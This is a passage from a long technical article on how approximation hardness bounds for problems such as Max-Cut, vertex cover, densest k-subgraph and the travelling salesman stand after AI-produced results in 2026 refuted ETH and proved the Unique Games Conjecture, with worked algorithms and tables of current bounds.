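Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search. The version with the best running time tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so on any input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and no computer could store a formula large enough to reach either threshold.

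An algorithm that avoids exhaustive search isn't necessarily faster on inputs of practical size. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the appendix proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. They found that it guarantees no gain over 2ⁿ steps until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Majdoddin's crossover points for Anthropic's algorithm are smaller but still far too large to matter in practice. Using a proved limit on algorithms with the same grid structure, Majdoddin also estimates that none of them can gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A usable algorithm would therefore need a new idea as well as better constants.

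The October algorithms don't make a system less secure if its security depends on nobody solving a certain 3-SAT formula. An argument that cites ETH as the reason the system is secure needs a new basis, but its conclusion may still be true.

ETH implies nothing about how long a formula of a particular size takes to solve, because its constant c could be any positive number. If c were 0.05, a formula with 400 variables might take only 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and ETH would still be true. Estimates of how long a given formula will take to solve have to come from the performance of actual solvers.

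The refutation also doesn't carry over to every NP-hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among the problems that can be solved in subexponential time by translating them into 3-SAT. Vertex cover asks for the fewest nodes of a network that touch every link, and independent set asks for the most nodes with no links between them. The known translation no longer works if the chosen nodes must form a connected network. The natural way of expressing connectedness uses about n log n variables for n nodes, which makes the exponent in the new running time larger than n. For a similar reason, Computational Complexity reports nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

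### NP-hardness does not exclude 2^√n

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but not slower ones. An NP-hard problem could have an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, which isn't polynomial because √n eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of log n. At n = 400, this is 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

| n | n³ | 2^√n | 2^(0.05n) | 2ⁿ |
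|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1,024 | 32 | 10³⁰ |
| 400 | 64 million | 1 million | 1 million | 10¹²⁰ |
| 1,600 | 4 billion | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁸² |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

At n = 400, the 2^√n algorithm is even faster than one that takes n³ steps. Some NP-hard problems do have algorithms of this type. For example, finding a round trip through every town on a planar map, where roads never cross, takes 2^O(√n) steps. A ceiling based only on NP-hardness can't rule out such an algorithm for its own problem, and that algorithm may be all an attacker needs in practice.

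SH does exclude 2^√n for 3-SAT, at least for large n. How much it excludes for another problem depends on how much the reduction enlarges the inputs. Let s be the number of variables plus clauses in a formula. Brunner and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time reduction turns the formula into an instance of size N, with N about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms for the target problem with running time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)), for every ε > 0. For vertex cover, b is 1, so SH excludes 2^(n^0.99). For the planar round trip, b is 2, so SH excludes 2^(n^0.49) but allows the known algorithm. ETH would exclude slightly more in both cases, including 2^(n/log n) for vertex cover.

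The October algorithms are consistent with SH because n/√log n is larger than n^0.99 once n is large enough. But *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) acknowledges that how far to trust SH is disputed. One reason for caution is that several other long-standing conjectures about running times were refuted in the same month, including the one that finding three numbers with sum zero in a list of n takes about n² steps. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) refutes another, on Max-k-SAT, using an ingredient that also appears in OpenAI's algorithm, so the new techniques already work on more than one problem. Brunner and colleagues suggest that if SH fails, the next weaker assumption would be that satisfiability takes 2^(n^β) steps for some smaller β, where n is now the length of the formula.

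### Approximation bounds after the refutation

Every bound that shows an approximation ratio to be NP-hard still holds, since the refutation does not affect P ≠ NP. Bounds that rested on the Unique Games Conjecture now also need only P ≠ NP, because OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, as *What the Machine Invented* describes it, is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT.

A single paper can contain bounds of both kinds. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* concerns treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Its reduction from 3-SAT proves that approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard, and this result still holds. The paper also derives from ETH that computing treewidth exactly takes 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0, but this bound is no longer supported. Brunner and colleagues derive a bound nearly as strong from SH, which excludes 2^(n^(1−ε))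 for every ε > 0.

Other approximation bounds describe how much extra time each gain in precision requires. The Euclidean Steiner tree problem is to connect n points with the shortest possible network, which may include additional junctions. For points in the plane, Gap-ETH would have implied that getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest length takes time exponential in 1/ε, which matches the known algorithms. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* proves a slightly weaker bound from SH. It also notes that the corresponding Gap-ETH bounds for the travelling salesman problem in Euclidean space are open again.

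### Densest k-subgraph

The loss matters most for problems that have no NP-hardness bound. In densest k-subgraph, the task is to choose k nodes from a network of n nodes so that they have as many links among them as possible. The best known polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio of about n^(1/4), or about 10 for a network of 10,000 nodes. But *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) reports that nobody has proved NP-hardness for any ratio, not even 1.001. So if we assume only P ≠ NP, nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm that comes within 0.1% of the optimum on every network.

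Until October 2026, the best lower bounds for approximating Densest k-Subgraph came from ETH and Gap-ETH. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) proved both bounds. The one from Gap-ETH excluded every ratio of the form n^o(1), meaning n to a power that shrinks towards zero. Manurangsi revised the paper within days of the refutation. The new version assumes SH and excludes the ratio 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0.

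The proof starts from a formula with v variables that is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, meaning that no assignment satisfies more than a fixed share of its clauses, below 100%. It builds a network with one node for every way of setting ℓ of the variables, and links two nodes if they agree on the variables they share and together break no clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the nodes that agree with any one satisfying assignment are all linked to one another, and there is one such node for each choice of ℓ variables. If the formula is far from satisfiable, any set of that many nodes has only a tiny share of the possible links. A good approximation algorithm could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart.

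The proof needs ℓ to be at least a constant times v^(3/4), which makes this network enormous. With 10,000 variables, and taking the constant as 1, ℓ is 1,000 and the network has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes. Just writing it down takes more than polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for densest k-subgraph wouldn't give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Assuming P ≠ NP therefore isn't enough to rule out a fast algorithm for densest k-subgraph. But such an algorithm would give a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(v^(1−γ)) steps for some γ > 0, which contradicts SH.

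Two other proofs use weaker assumptions, but each excludes only some fixed ratio above 1. The reduction in *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) takes only about 2^√m steps for a formula with m clauses. Khot's 2006 proof uses an even weaker assumption. Raghavendra and Steurer excluded every fixed ratio, but they assumed a stronger version of the Unique Games Conjecture, with an extra condition on how the constraints connect. The theorem OpenAI proved doesn't include that condition.

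| Excluded ratio for densest k-subgraph | Sufficient assumption |
|---|---|
| 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for every fixed ε > 0 | SH |
| Every fixed ratio | The stronger version of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| Some fixed ratio above 1 | 3-SAT with m clauses takes more than about 2^√m steps |
| Some fixed ratio above 1 | For some ε > 0, some problem in NP takes more than 2^(n^ε) steps, even with random choices |
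| None known | P ≠ NP |

If 3-SAT algorithms continue to improve, the bound from SH will be the first of the bounds based on running times to fail. This bound may not matter much at realistic network sizes anyway. For ε = 0.1 it excludes a ratio of 2^((log n)^0.9), with logarithms to base 2, while the known algorithm achieves roughly 2^((log n)/4). A correct lower bound can't exclude a ratio that an algorithm achieves, so this one can apply only where the excluded ratio is smaller than the achieved ratio. Ignoring constants, this requires log n to exceed 4¹⁰, which means a network of more than 2^1,048,576 nodes. With ε = 0.5 the same calculation gives only 65,536 nodes, but the excluded ratio then grows much more slowly.

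Bounds for other problems depend on this one. *Approximation Algorithms for Matroidal Prerequisite Systems* (July 2026), on choosing items that have prerequisites, derived its hardness result from the Gap-ETH bound for densest k-subgraph. Its reduction is still valid, so the result can be restated under SH, though it then rules out only a smaller ratio.

### Clique and dominating set

A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node is linked to at least one of them. The standard polynomial-time bounds for finding the largest clique and the smallest dominating set are NP-hardness results, and they still hold. Gap-ETH supported stronger bounds for the case where the best solution is small and the network is huge.

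Let k be the size of the best solution, and let the algorithm run for t(k) times a polynomial in the size of the network, where t can grow as fast as we like. Under Gap-ETH, even with this much time, no algorithm can guarantee a clique whose size grows with k, or a dominating set whose size is bounded by any function of k.

Other proofs fully replace the bound for dominating set. In 2018 Karthik, Laekhanukit and Manurangsi derived it from FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time F(k) × n^c, where F is any computable function and c is a fixed number. The refutation of ETH doesn't affect this assumption. For clique, other proofs replace only part of the bound. Lin used the same assumption to exclude every fixed ratio in 2021, and Karthik and Khot used it to exclude ratios of k^o(1) in 2022. Neither result excludes a ratio of √k, which the bound from Gap-ETH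 did.

ETH also implied that finding a clique of size k takes time about n^(ck) for some c > 0, so one could do little better than checking every set of k nodes. FPT ≠ W[1] is too weak to imply this, because it allows a running time such as n^√k. Molter describes a proposal by Szeider to recover the old bound by assuming that a related problem is hard, namely finding a clique with one node from each row of a k × k grid. The assumption is that this takes about as long as trying all k^k choices, up to a constant factor in the exponent. ETH used to imply this, so the proposal assumes one of the lost lower bounds in order to recover others.

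An assumption chosen to fit a particular proof can fail quickly. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (2026), on dividing points into k compact clusters, examines a hypothesis that another 2026 paper used in a reduction. The hypothesis, which concerns covering the links of a network, is false in the range the reduction needs, because a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two cases that are supposed to be indistinguishable.

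## Problems where the best algorithm meets the lower bound

When a known algorithm achieves the best guarantee that a lower bound allows, no gap remains between them. If the bound assumes only P ≠ NP, the limit is as firm as anyone can currently make it. Max-3SAT is one such problem. Clique reached the same state in 2006, set cover in 2014, and Max-Cut and vertex cover in October 2026, when OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC).

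### Set cover and clique

In set cover, we have n items and a collection of sets, and we want the fewest sets that together contain every item. For example, a security firm might want to place as few cameras as possible while keeping every doorway in view. The greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the set that contains the most uncovered items. Suppose the best solution uses k sets. At any stage, those k sets cover all the remaining items, so one of them contains at least 1/k of those items, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After t steps, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t items remain, which is less than n × e^(−t/k). Once t reaches k ln n, fewer than one item remains, which means none do, so the algorithm needs at most k ln n sets, rounded up. Its approximation ratio is therefore about ln n, or about 14 for a million items.

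Johnson and Lovász published this analysis of the greedy algorithm for set cover in the mid-1970s. In 1996 Feige proved, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − ε) ln n for any fixed ε > 0. Dana Moshkovitz showed in 2012 that P ≠ NP would be enough if a strong version of the PCP theorem held, and Dinur and Steurer proved enough of that version in 2014. Their proof established, about 40 years after the original analysis, that the method most programmers would try first has essentially the best possible guarantee if P ≠ NP.

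In the clique problem, we want the largest clique in a network of n nodes. A single node counts as a clique, so an algorithm that outputs one node has a ratio of at most n. Håstad proved in 1996 that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. His proof needed an assumption about randomized algorithms, which Zuckerman replaced with P ≠ NP in 2006. For a million nodes and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the task proved hard is to distinguish networks that contain a clique of 250,000 nodes from networks whose largest clique has about four. The best known algorithms improve on the ratio n by a few factors of log n, which is less than n^ε for large n, so the algorithms and the hardness result agree on the exponent of n.

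### Vertex cover

The vertex cover problem is to choose as few nodes as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple algorithm picks any link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until no such link remains. The picked links share no nodes, and every cover must include at least one end of each, so the algorithm chooses at most twice as many nodes as necessary. This method dates from the 1970s, and nobody has found a fast algorithm that guarantees a fixed ratio below 2.

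The lower bounds for vertex cover took much longer to approach 2. Håstad ruled out ratios below 7/6 in 1997, and Dinur and Safra raised this to 1.36 in 2002. Work that Khot, Minzer and Safra completed in 2018 raised it to √2 (about 1.414). Khot and Regev had already shown in 2003 that the UGC would rule out every fixed ratio below 2.

### The Goemans-Williamson algorithm for Max-Cut

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin to place each node puts half the links between the groups on average, and for decades no fast algorithm guaranteed a fixed share of the optimum noticeably above half. In 1994 Goemans and Williamson found one that guarantees 87.8%.

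1. Give each node i a number xᵢ, which is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 equals 1 if the link between i and j is cut and 0 if it isn't, so the task is to maximise the sum of these expressions over all links. This is still NP-hard.
2. Replace each number by an arrow of length 1 in n-dimensional space, and each product xᵢxⱼ by the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows. A link now contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. Every division into two groups is still available, because we can point the two groups in opposite directions, so the new maximum is at least OPT. Unlike the original problem, this one has no false peaks, and a method called semidefinite programming finds the maximum to any desired precision in polynomial time.
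3. Cut the space in two with a random flat surface (a hyperplane) through the origin, and group the nodes by the side their arrows fall on. Two arrows at an angle θ end up on different sides with probability θ/180°.

We can now compare, link by link, what the random cut achieves with what the relaxed problem promised.

| Angle between the arrows | Probability of cutting the link | Contribution to the relaxed maximum | Ratio |
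|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.8786 |
| 150° | 0.833 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio has its minimum, 0.87856, at about 133.6°. The expected number of cut links is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxed maximum, whatever the angles are. Since the relaxed maximum is at least OPT, the expected number is also at least 0.878 × OPT. Later work removed the need for randomness.

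For example, the best cut of a ring of five nodes contains four of the five links. In the relaxed problem, neighbouring nodes get arrows 144° apart, so each link contributes 0.9045 and the total is 4.52. A random hyperplane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so it cuts four links on average, which is optimal in this case. But the relaxed value of 4.52 alone would not show that four is the best possible.

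*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that before October 2026, the strongest bound from P ≠ NP excluded guarantees above 16/17, or 94.1%. Researchers had to assume the UGC to exclude guarantees between 87.8% and 94.1%.

### Unique games

A unique game is a network in which every node needs a label from a fixed list, and every link has a constraint that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Suppose that the labels are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and that three nodes a, b and c have these constraints:

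- a and b differ in the second bit only
- b and c differ in the first bit only
- a and c are equal

Once a has a label, the first constraint allows only one label for b, which is why the game is called unique. If the first two constraints hold, a and c differ in both bits, which violates the third, so the best labelling satisfies two of the three.

If all the constraints in a game can be satisfied at once, finding the labels is easy. We try each label for one node and follow the constraints to work out the other labels. This stops working when even 1% of the constraints have to fail, because a long chain of constraints will probably include a bad one, and we can't tell which.

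Khot conjectured in 2002 that such games are hard to approximate even very roughly. Under the conjecture, for every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labeling satisfies at least a 1 − ε share of the constraints from games where no labeling satisfies more than a δ share. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives a formal version of the conjecture. If ε and δ are both 1%, the task is to distinguish games that are at least 99% satisfiable from games that are at most 1% satisfiable. Random labels satisfy a 1/R share of the constraints on average, so games of the second kind exist only if there are at least 100 labels.

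### Why the conjecture makes 87.8% optimal

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell found a reduction from unique games to Max-Cut in 2004. For each node of the game, it creates 2^R new nodes, one for every string of R bits. If the game's node has label i, the intended cut groups its strings by their ith bit. To make a link, the reduction takes a random string, flips each bit with probability 0.845 to get a second string, and joins the two. The intended cut separates them whenever the ith bit flips, so it cuts 84.5% of the links. In the full construction, the two strings belong to nodes of the game that share a neighbour, and the reduction reorders their bits to match the constraints.

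The danger is that some other cut, unrelated to any label, might do just as well. One candidate is the majority cut, which groups the strings by whether they contain more ones than zeros. For large R it cuts only about 74.2% of the links. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, two strings that differ in 84.5% of their positions become arrows 133.6° apart, and the majority cut separates them about as often as a random hyperplane would. In 2005 Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved that every cut in which no single bit has much influence cuts at most about this fraction of the links.

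A cut that beats 74.2% by a fixed margin must therefore have influential bits in many of the groups of strings. Labels chosen from those bits satisfy a noticeable share of the game's constraints, so if at most a tiny share can hold, no such cut exists. The reduction produces networks where the best cut has either nearly 84.5% of the links or barely more than 74.2%, and 0.742/0.845 is the Goemans-Williamson ratio. The flip probability was chosen to match the angle at which the random hyperplane does worst.

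Raghavendra generalised this in 2008 to all constraint satisfaction problems, in which variables take values from a fixed finite list, each constraint involves a limited number of variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. He showed how to convert any instance whose relaxed value exceeds its true optimum into a reduction from unique games. The ring of five nodes has a relaxed value of 4.52 and a true optimum of 4, so under the UGC this one instance implies that guaranteeing more than 88.5% of the optimum for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Worse instances give stronger bounds, and Raghavendra also gave a fast algorithm whose guarantee comes as close as we like to the ratio on the worst instance. Under the UGC, the algorithm and the lower bound therefore meet for every problem of this type, even when the ratio at which they meet is unknown.

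Finding exactly where the best algorithm and the lower bound meet can take much more work. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, studied formulas that mix short and long clauses. They used GPT-6 Astra to find instances where the optimum of the relaxed problem is especially far above the true optimum. Applied to these instances, Raghavendra's theorem gives a limit of 87.42% when clauses have up to five variables and 87.34% when they have up to nine. Both are slightly below the 87.5% limit that applies when every clause has exactly three. The paper lists the UGC among its assumptions, but the UGC has been proved, so the only remaining assumption is P ≠ NP.

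Raghavendra's theorem doesn't apply to vertex cover and set cover, where a solution must satisfy every constraint, so those problems need their own reductions. The theorem also gives no bound for instances in which all the constraints can be satisfied, because such unique games are easy to solve. Hardness results for these instances start from other games, in which a label at one end of a link may be compatible with several at the other.

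### The proof

On 11 September 2026, Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours that OpenAI had proved the UGC, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two co-authors then rushed to publish a related result, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), about fully satisfiable games in which each label can be compatible with four others. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October.

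OpenAI's reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a unique game whose labels are bit strings and whose constraints specify which bits must differ, as in the three-node example. *What the Machine Invented* describes the reduction's main new ingredient, a way of encoding the labels. Reductions of this type write out each label as a long table of values, and each constraint compares entries at slightly different positions. Nearly every comparison should pass if the table encodes a real label and fail if it doesn't.

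The 2018 work on vertex cover used tables that came from linear functions, and the value in a correct table changed about half the time between nearby positions. That work therefore proved hardness only for games in which about half the constraints can hold, instead of nearly all. OpenAI's tables come from a nonlinear function whose value rarely changes between the positions compared. The comparisons still detect incorrect tables well enough to complete the proof using one of the main theorems from 2018.

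The Lean version has 475 files and also proves that 2018 theorem from scratch. Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that the formal statement may differ from the theorem people had in mind. For example, a formal statement of the UGC that let the number of labels grow with the formula would be much weaker. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the Lean version's statement fixes the labels in advance and lets ε and δ vary independently.

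The written proof is much harder to follow. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages sent on the night of the release by Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards the conjecture for most of her career. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked GPT-6 Astra what the comparison test guarantees, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She described the code as "alien craziness", unlike the codes researchers had used before, and she still thinks a more natural one might work.

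Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, asked Claude for a more readable version and posted it within two weeks of the release. In his blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he hopes that people, with or without AI, will eventually produce simpler proofs, as happened with the PCP theorem. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding that theorem's original proof, but Irit Dinur later found a much simpler one.

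*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists separate OpenAI papers that prove the new limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover directly from older hardness results, without using the UGC. Moshkovitz also mentions a direct proof for all constraint satisfaction problems. An error in the proof of the UGC would therefore reopen these gaps only if the direct proofs also failed.

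### What a closed gap gives a safety argument

The table compares the four problems, where ε is any fixed positive number. All the lower bounds assume only P ≠ NP.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | Previous lower bound | Current lower bound | Year the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | Ratio n, less a few factors of log n | n^(1/2−ε) | n^(1−ε) | 2006 |
| Set cover | Ratio of about ln n | A fixed fraction of ln n | (1 − ε) ln n | 2014 |
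| Max-Cut | 87.8% of the optimum | 94.1% + ε | 87.8% + ε | 2026 |
| Vertex cover | Ratio 2 | √2 − ε | 2 − ε | 2026 |

The range of guarantees still open for Max-Cut shrank by more than six percentage points at once, and every ratio from 1.414 up to 2 was ruled out for vertex cover. Before that, anyone making a cautious safety argument had to allow that an AI system might discover a fast algorithm guaranteeing 94% for Max-Cut. They can now assume that no fast algorithm will ever guarantee more than 87.8% on all networks, unless P = NP.

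Limits on approximation that depend on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP are riskier. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) or the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either soon. Ten years later, AI proved the UGC and refuted SETH in the same month. P ≠ NP is still open, and the blog's *Open No More* (2026) reports that none of the results OpenAI released on 6 October brings it closer to being settled. In the blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that settling it needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

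Even a firm ceiling applies only to the measure of quality in its statement. If the best division of a network cuts 99% of the links, the Goemans-Williamson algorithm guarantees to cut about 93.6%. That can leave about 6.4% of the links uncut, more than six times the 1% left by the best division. If the best division cuts 99.99%, that factor rises to about 64. The problem of minimizing uncut links is called Min-UnCut, and another of OpenAI's direct proofs shows that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. The best division is the same in both problems, so how well an algorithm does depends on whether its user cares about cut or uncut links.

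The same thing happens with vertex cover and clique. The nodes outside a vertex cover have no links among them, so they would form a clique if we swapped the linked and unlinked pairs. Finding the smallest cover therefore also finds the largest clique in the swapped network. Yet a fast algorithm achieves a ratio of 2 for vertex cover, while no fast algorithm can achieve a ratio much better than n, the number of nodes, for clique. If a network of 1,000 nodes has a smallest cover of 500, an algorithm with a ratio of 2 may choose all 1,000, which leaves no nodes for the clique.

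Restricting the instances can also raise the best achievable guarantee. Feige, Karpinski and Langberg showed in 2002 that a fast algorithm guarantees at least 92.1% for Max-Cut when no node has more than three links. This doesn't contradict the limit of 87.8%, because the networks in the hardness proof have nodes with many more links. A safety argument about sparse networks would need a bound proved for sparse networks.

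The running time of the reductions also limits what these hardness bounds imply, especially those that rely on the UGC. *What the Machine Invented* notes that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's reduction grows like a tower of powers as the required precision increases. Suppose the reduction turns a formula of size s into a network of size s¹⁰⁰. Even under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it would then rule out only algorithms that take fewer than about 2^(N^0.01) steps on a network of size N. For N equal to a million, that is between two and three steps.

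In 2010, Arora, Barak and Steurer found an algorithm in this range for unique games. It takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches zero as the share of constraints that must fail approaches zero.

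## Problems where a gap remains

Most well-studied optimization problems still have a gap between the best known algorithm and the strongest lower bound. The table shows nine of them as of December 2026, where n is the number of cities or nodes and ε is any fixed positive number. Years are in brackets.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | Excluded by the lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
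| Travelling salesman, metric distances | 3/2 − 2 × 10⁻³⁰ (2026) | Ratios below 111/110 (2025) | P ≠ NP |
| Travelling salesman, asymmetric distances | About 12.26 (2026) | Ratios below 75/74 (2013) | P ≠ NP |
| Steiner tree | ln 4 + ε, about 1.39 (2010) | Ratios below 96/95 (2002) | P ≠ NP |
| Colouring 3-colourable networks | About n^0.195 colours (2026) | Every fixed number of colours (2026) | P ≠ NP |
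| Sparsest cut, general version | About √log n × log log n (2005) | Every fixed ratio (2005) | P ≠ NP since 2026, the UGC before |
| Treewidth | About √log OPT (2005) | Ratios up to 1.00005 (2024) | P ≠ NP |
| k-median | 2 + ε (2025) | Ratios below 1 + 2/e, about 1.74 (2002) | P ≠ NP |
| Bin packing | OPT plus a multiple of log OPT bins (2015) | Exactly OPT bins (1970s) | P ≠ NP |
| Shortest common superstring | 2 (2026) | Ratios below 333/332 (2013) | P ≠ NP |

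Published bounds go out of date quickly. The 2021 list cited earlier gave 123/122 as the lower bound for the metric travelling salesman problem. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) still gave that figure in November 2026, although two papers had improved it by then. A safety argument that depends on a bound should therefore take it from the newest paper on that bound rather than from the introduction of a paper about something else.

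### The metric travelling salesman

Christofides and Serdyukov independently found the 3/2 algorithm in the 1970s. It works as follows.

1. Find the shortest network of links that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best tour.
2. Mark every city where an odd number of these links meet. The number of marked cities is always even, because each link has two ends. Pair them up so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, which takes polynomial time, and add a link for each pair.
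3. Every city now has an even number of links, so some round trip uses each link exactly once. Follow it, skipping cities already visited.

The added links have a total length of at most half of OPT. A ring that visits only the marked cities, in the order the best tour reaches them, is no longer than OPT because direct routes are never longer than detours. Alternate legs of this ring pair up the marked cities in one way, and the remaining legs pair them in another. The two pairings together are no longer than OPT, so the shorter one is at most OPT/2.

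Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan made the first improvement on 3/2 for general metric distances in 2021. They kept steps 2 and 3 but replaced the shortest network with a random one. Their algorithm first solves the subtour relaxation, which gives each link a value of at least 0. The values must add up to 2 at each city and to at least 2 across the boundary of every group of cities. A real tour satisfies these rules with values of 0 and 1, so the shortest relaxed solution is never longer than OPT. The algorithm then draws a random connecting tree in which each link appears with a probability close to its value. On average, the tree is no longer than the relaxed solution, and the pairing is slightly less than half as long as that solution.

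The original paper proved a saving of only a little over 10⁻³⁶. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) explains why it is so small. The pairing gets shorter when the random tree crosses the boundaries of certain groups of cities exactly the right number of times. The original proof could guarantee only that this happens with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the saving is proportional to the square of that probability. Better estimates raised the saving to 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴ in 2024 and to just over 2 × 10⁻³⁰ in September 2026. *Metric TSP* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems, attributes the tiny number to lossy bookkeeping in the proof, and the algorithm may do far better than anyone can prove.

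Suppose the best tour is 1,000 km long. The Christofides–Serdyukov algorithm guarantees a tour of at most 1,500 km. All later improvements together lower that limit by 2 × 10⁻²⁴ metres, about a billionth of the width of a proton. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, proved that guaranteeing less than 1,009.1 km is NP-hard. The range between these two limits, about 491 km, remains open.

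The proven limit on AI capability for this problem therefore excludes only guarantees below 1,009.1 km. A fast AI system that guaranteed 1,010 km on every map would astonish specialists but contradict no theorem. The lower bound has also moved slowly. According to Nagda and colleagues, it excluded guarantees below 1,000.2 km in 1999 and below 1,004.6 km in 2006. *New Inapproximability Bounds for TSP* (Karpinski, Lampis and Schmied, 2013) raised it to 1,008.2 km, and the two improvements since have added less than a kilometre.

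### What changes with other distances

In the asymmetric version, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, as with one-way streets. The 3/2 algorithm fails here because the round trip in step 3 may follow a link in its longer direction. Researchers didn't know whether any fixed ratio was possible until Svensson, Tarnawski and Végh found an algorithm less than ten years ago, eventually with a ratio of 506. Others lowered this to 22 and then 17. *Better approximation guarantee for Asymmetric TSP* (Vygen, 2026) lowered it to below 15 in March, and by November *A Common Improved Bound for Asymmetric TSP and Path TSP* (Hajiaghayi and Yun, 2026) had lowered it to about 12.26.

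These algorithms shrink whole regions of the map to single points, find a tour of the simplified map, and then complete the tour inside each region. A longer route through a region leaves less of it to visit later. The basic method allows for the longest route through each region, whichever one the tour uses. Hajiaghayi and Yun track the actual route, so they can weigh its length against the later travel it saves. They also mention another way to reach a fixed ratio, using a construction that OpenAI published in October, but the constant it gives is unspecified.

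Better guarantees are possible when the distances have more structure. In the graphic version, the distance between two cities is the number of links on the shortest path between them in a network. Gupta and colleagues lowered the ratio for this version from 7/5 to 89/64 in November 2026, the first improvement in 14 years. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) improved the lower bound for the version in which every distance is 1 or 2. The table scales each version so that the best tour is 1,000 km.

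| Distances | A fast algorithm guarantees at most | No fast algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | No fixed limit | Any fixed multiple of 1,000 km |
| Asymmetric | 12,260 km | 1,013.5 km |
| Metric | 1,500 km | 1,009.1 km |
| Graphic | 1,390.6 km | 1,000.9 km |
| Each distance 1 or 2 | 1,142.9 km | 1,001.9 km |
| Straight lines in the plane | Any length above 1,000 km | Only 1,000 km itself is excluded |

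The travelling salesman problem has no gap when the cities are points in the plane with straight-line distances between them, because a fast algorithm can get as close to the shortest tour as we like. The limit on how well the problem can be approximated therefore depends on how distances are defined.

The difficulty of the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the shortest network connecting certain points, also depends on the distances. In a general network, if the best solution is 1,000 km, the best known algorithm guarantees a solution of at most about 1,386 km, and the lower bound rules out guarantees below 1,010.5 km. *Steiner tree* (2026) notes that nobody has improved the guarantee since 2010. For points in the plane, fast algorithms again get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* settled a thirty-year-old question by showing that this fails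 in high dimensions. Once the number of dimensions grows in proportion to log n, getting within some fixed ratio above 1 is NP-hard.

### Relaxations have limits of their own

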